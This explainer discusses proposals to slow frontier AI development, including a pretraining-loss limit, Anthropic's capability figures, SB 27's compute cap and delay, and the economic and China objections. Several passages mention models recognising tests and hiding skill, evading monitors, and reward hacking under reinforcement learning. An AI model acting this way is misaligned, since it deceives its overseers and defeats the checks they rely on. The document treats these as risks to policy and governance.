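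The sevenfold figure does not mean that models are becoming more capable seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training. The recent speed therefore looks especially high compared with a long period of little improvement. Between roughly the same two periods, growth in the top score on Epoch AI's index sped up by a factor of only about 1.4.

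There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and other readers wondered whether the company had corrected for GPT-4o dividing text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Mowshowitz doubts that such errors explain the shape. A change in tokens in 2024 would not easily explain a fall that began in 2026, though it could have distorted the earlier, slower trend that METR uses as its baseline.

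### Nearly the same loss, 22 points apart

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its losses, and Kaplan published them four days later. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The index is Anthropic's version of the ECI.

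| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because of reinforcement learning. That gap equals 19 months of progress at the earlier trend among Anthropic's models, which was about 13.6 points a year. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points less, so a minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let OpenAI build o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

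These figures rule out loss as a way to rank finished models. They are weaker evidence against a limit on pretraining, because the same reinforcement learning might have made GPT-4.5 stronger than o3. A limit on loss would block one of two main routes to a more capable model.

The second drawback Kaplan gives is that companies could change the number without changing the model's ability, for example by changing the mix of training data or the test format. The third is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because rewarding results can encourage reward hacking. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

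Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These measures suit the purpose better because a capability index picks up gains from reinforcement learning, and the other two address the loss of control that worries the letter's signatories. All three are hard to measure, though. METR's estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with the method, and a model that recognises a test could hide its skill at evading monitors. A company would also get most of these results only after the dangerous model existed.

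A pacing agreement could use loss as an early warning during training and Kaplan's measures afterwards. Pachocki had already written of "perplexity and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than their exchange suggests. They would still have to settle whether a company must stop when it reaches any one of the limits or only when it reaches all of them. Under the second rule, a company could keep going by keeping a single measure below its limit. SB 1047 stopped covering efficient models in much the same way, after an amendment changed the "or" between its criteria to "and".

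### Gaming a limit, and progress that piles up behind it

Thomas Larsen, who led the Center for AI Policy when it proposed licences based on a test score, now works at the AI Futures Project. He and two colleagues examined the simplest form of Pachocki's idea, in which companies would not train any model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They concluded that this would be good, but not as good as other pacing proposals.

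One reason is that companies could game it. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives a probability of zero to tokens that do occur. An auditor would notice that at once, but a milder version could be harder to spot. Suppose a model has a true loss of 0.70, and its developer trains it to give a probability of one in ten billion to a group of tokens that make up 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens has a loss of 23, so the average becomes

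*0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 23 ≈ 0.92*

On paper the model is now worse than GPT-4. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to reveal what its developer had hidden. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest auditor. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would make its loss hard to compare with other models' losses.

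A more serious objection is that a limit doesn't stop research. Companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in their largest models, and this unused progress, which researchers call an overhang, would accumulate. Someone could steal it, or a company could use it to catch up very quickly if the limit ended or the company broke it.

In a hypothetical example, the record stands at 166 and would normally rise 14 points a year. A limit holds it there for a year while companies find new methods at half the usual pace, enough to raise the record by seven points. When the limit ends, a company uses all the new methods in its next model and the record jumps to 173. Without the limit it would have reached 180 by then, so the limit has delayed the rise by half a year. But evaluators have to deal with a seven-point increase in a single model.

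Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what people do with the year. If they develop better monitoring, they will be in a better position at 173 than if the record had passed it six months earlier. If they do nothing, they will face the same progress more abruptly. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained. They also think governments might lift a limit gradually or keep it, in which case the jump might never come.

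Other pacing rules have the same problem, since a company required to use its chips to serve customers could switch them back to research when the rule ended. Pachocki's limit would hold back somewhat less progress because it lets companies keep improving models after pretraining. But that allowance is also its greatest weakness, because Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems.

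They favour the limit anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think auditors would probably notice blatant gaming, and the companies could then amend the standard and extend it to later training. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods. That restriction would reduce the overhang, but an auditor would have to supervise what researchers study as well as which large models they train.

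### SB 27: limits on inputs and timing

On 8 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, in the California legislature. It would slow development without setting a limit on loss, benchmark scores or any other measure of ability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two mechanisms, both due to start on 1 April 2027. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

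The first mechanism caps the share of computing power that a "very large frontier developer" may use for frontier AI research and development. Such a developer must have spent more than $1 billion on this work in the past 12 months and trained at least one model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The bill combines the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested with the lower compute threshold that Anthropic has proposed.

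The second mechanism is a delay. Such a developer could not use a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to automate frontier AI research until a set period after it last changed the model's weights. During that period, it could still train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

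Suppose legislators chose a six-month wait, and the invented company behind Juniper finished training it on 1 May 2027. Customers could start using Juniper that day, but the company's own researchers would have to wait until 1 November. If the company trained it further in July, the wait would start again. The rule would prevent developers from spending half a year using a record-setting model for research before the public saw it.

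Neither mechanism depends on a score, so saturated benchmarks and poor elicitation could not undermine them. The drawback is that they apply equally to a model that has proved safe and to one that has alarmed all its testers. Because the research cap is a percentage, it also allows more research as a company acquires more chips. Under a 40% cap, a company with one million chips could use 400,000 for research, and 800,000 after doubling its total.

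From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. Very large developers would also have to publish reports on their models' capabilities, their compute use, and employees' answers about how much AI speeds up their work. The Office could act on these measurements, but the bill does not require any particular action when a model sets a record.

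Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, because a company could do its research with a new, small model instead of waiting. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as estimated, a new model just below the threshold would match a six-month-old one trained with about 2.4×10<sup>25</sup> operations. The exemption would therefore cancel the delay for a company whose older models were no larger than that, but a company with a six-month-old model of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would still do better using it. If efficiency improved 36-fold a year, the break-even size would rise to 6×10<sup>25</sup> operations.

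Enforcement would also start slowly. The bill requires independent checks of the compute figures only from October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator could not conduct its own audits before then. Developers could choose how to count their computing power, and start-ups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without delay. For each day of a violation, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million or a still unspecified percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. That would be a much stronger deterrent than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

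The bill's supporters hope it might gain about a year, though they call that quite optimistic. They also worry that it will come too late, because one of them thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the rules would take effect.

### The case against pacing

O'Shei objects to using perplexity as the yardstick, because it cannot show "what an agent will do when handed an API key", meaning access to other software. He does not oppose stopping until a company has shown that it can control its models. He would test how a model completes tasks, whether it stays within its permissions, and how it behaves in an isolated environment. Such tests measure the danger more directly, but they again face the problems of elicitation and of models that recognise when they are being tested. Lorica thinks AI's share of development work and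 people's ability to monitor these systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

Compute rules also have a definition problem, because SB 27 and the minimum shares both depend on deciding which work counts as improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, support pacing but concede that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, may also make it better at following instructions in general. Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, but would ignore activities that need little computing power. A company would then lose some harmless projects to the cap, but could not escape it simply by renaming its research.

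The economic objection is that a slowdown could hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI if it made investors doubt their expectations for the technology. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on those expectations, and calls data centre construction the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. The proposals differ in how much they risk this harm. Minimum shares for customers would let companies keep selling their current models, and might even make access cheaper, but would delay their future models.

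Delay also harms people by postponing whatever good later models would have done. Lifland and colleagues accept part of this argument. They prefer a risk ceiling partly because it would let companies proceed when they had strong evidence of safety, which would leave more time to use capable AI for safety research and other beneficial work. A fixed limit on loss or a fixed delay would apply whether or not companies had such evidence.

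American companies and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open models are closing the gap. Lifland and colleagues reply that Chinese companies learn partly from American models, by training on their output or stealing the methods behind them, so slowing American development would slow them too. How much it would slow them depends on how much of their progress comes from copying. Suppose Chinese companies are eight months behind and American companies make no progress for eight months. The Chinese companies would catch up if they needed no American help, but would still be four months behind if half their progress came from copying.

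An agreement that included China would avoid this problem, and some experts have suggested one modelled on nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification. Negotiators would need a measure that both countries could check without revealing their training methods. To check Pachocki's limit, inspectors would have to run a secret text through each side's unfinished models, which neither government has agreed to allow.
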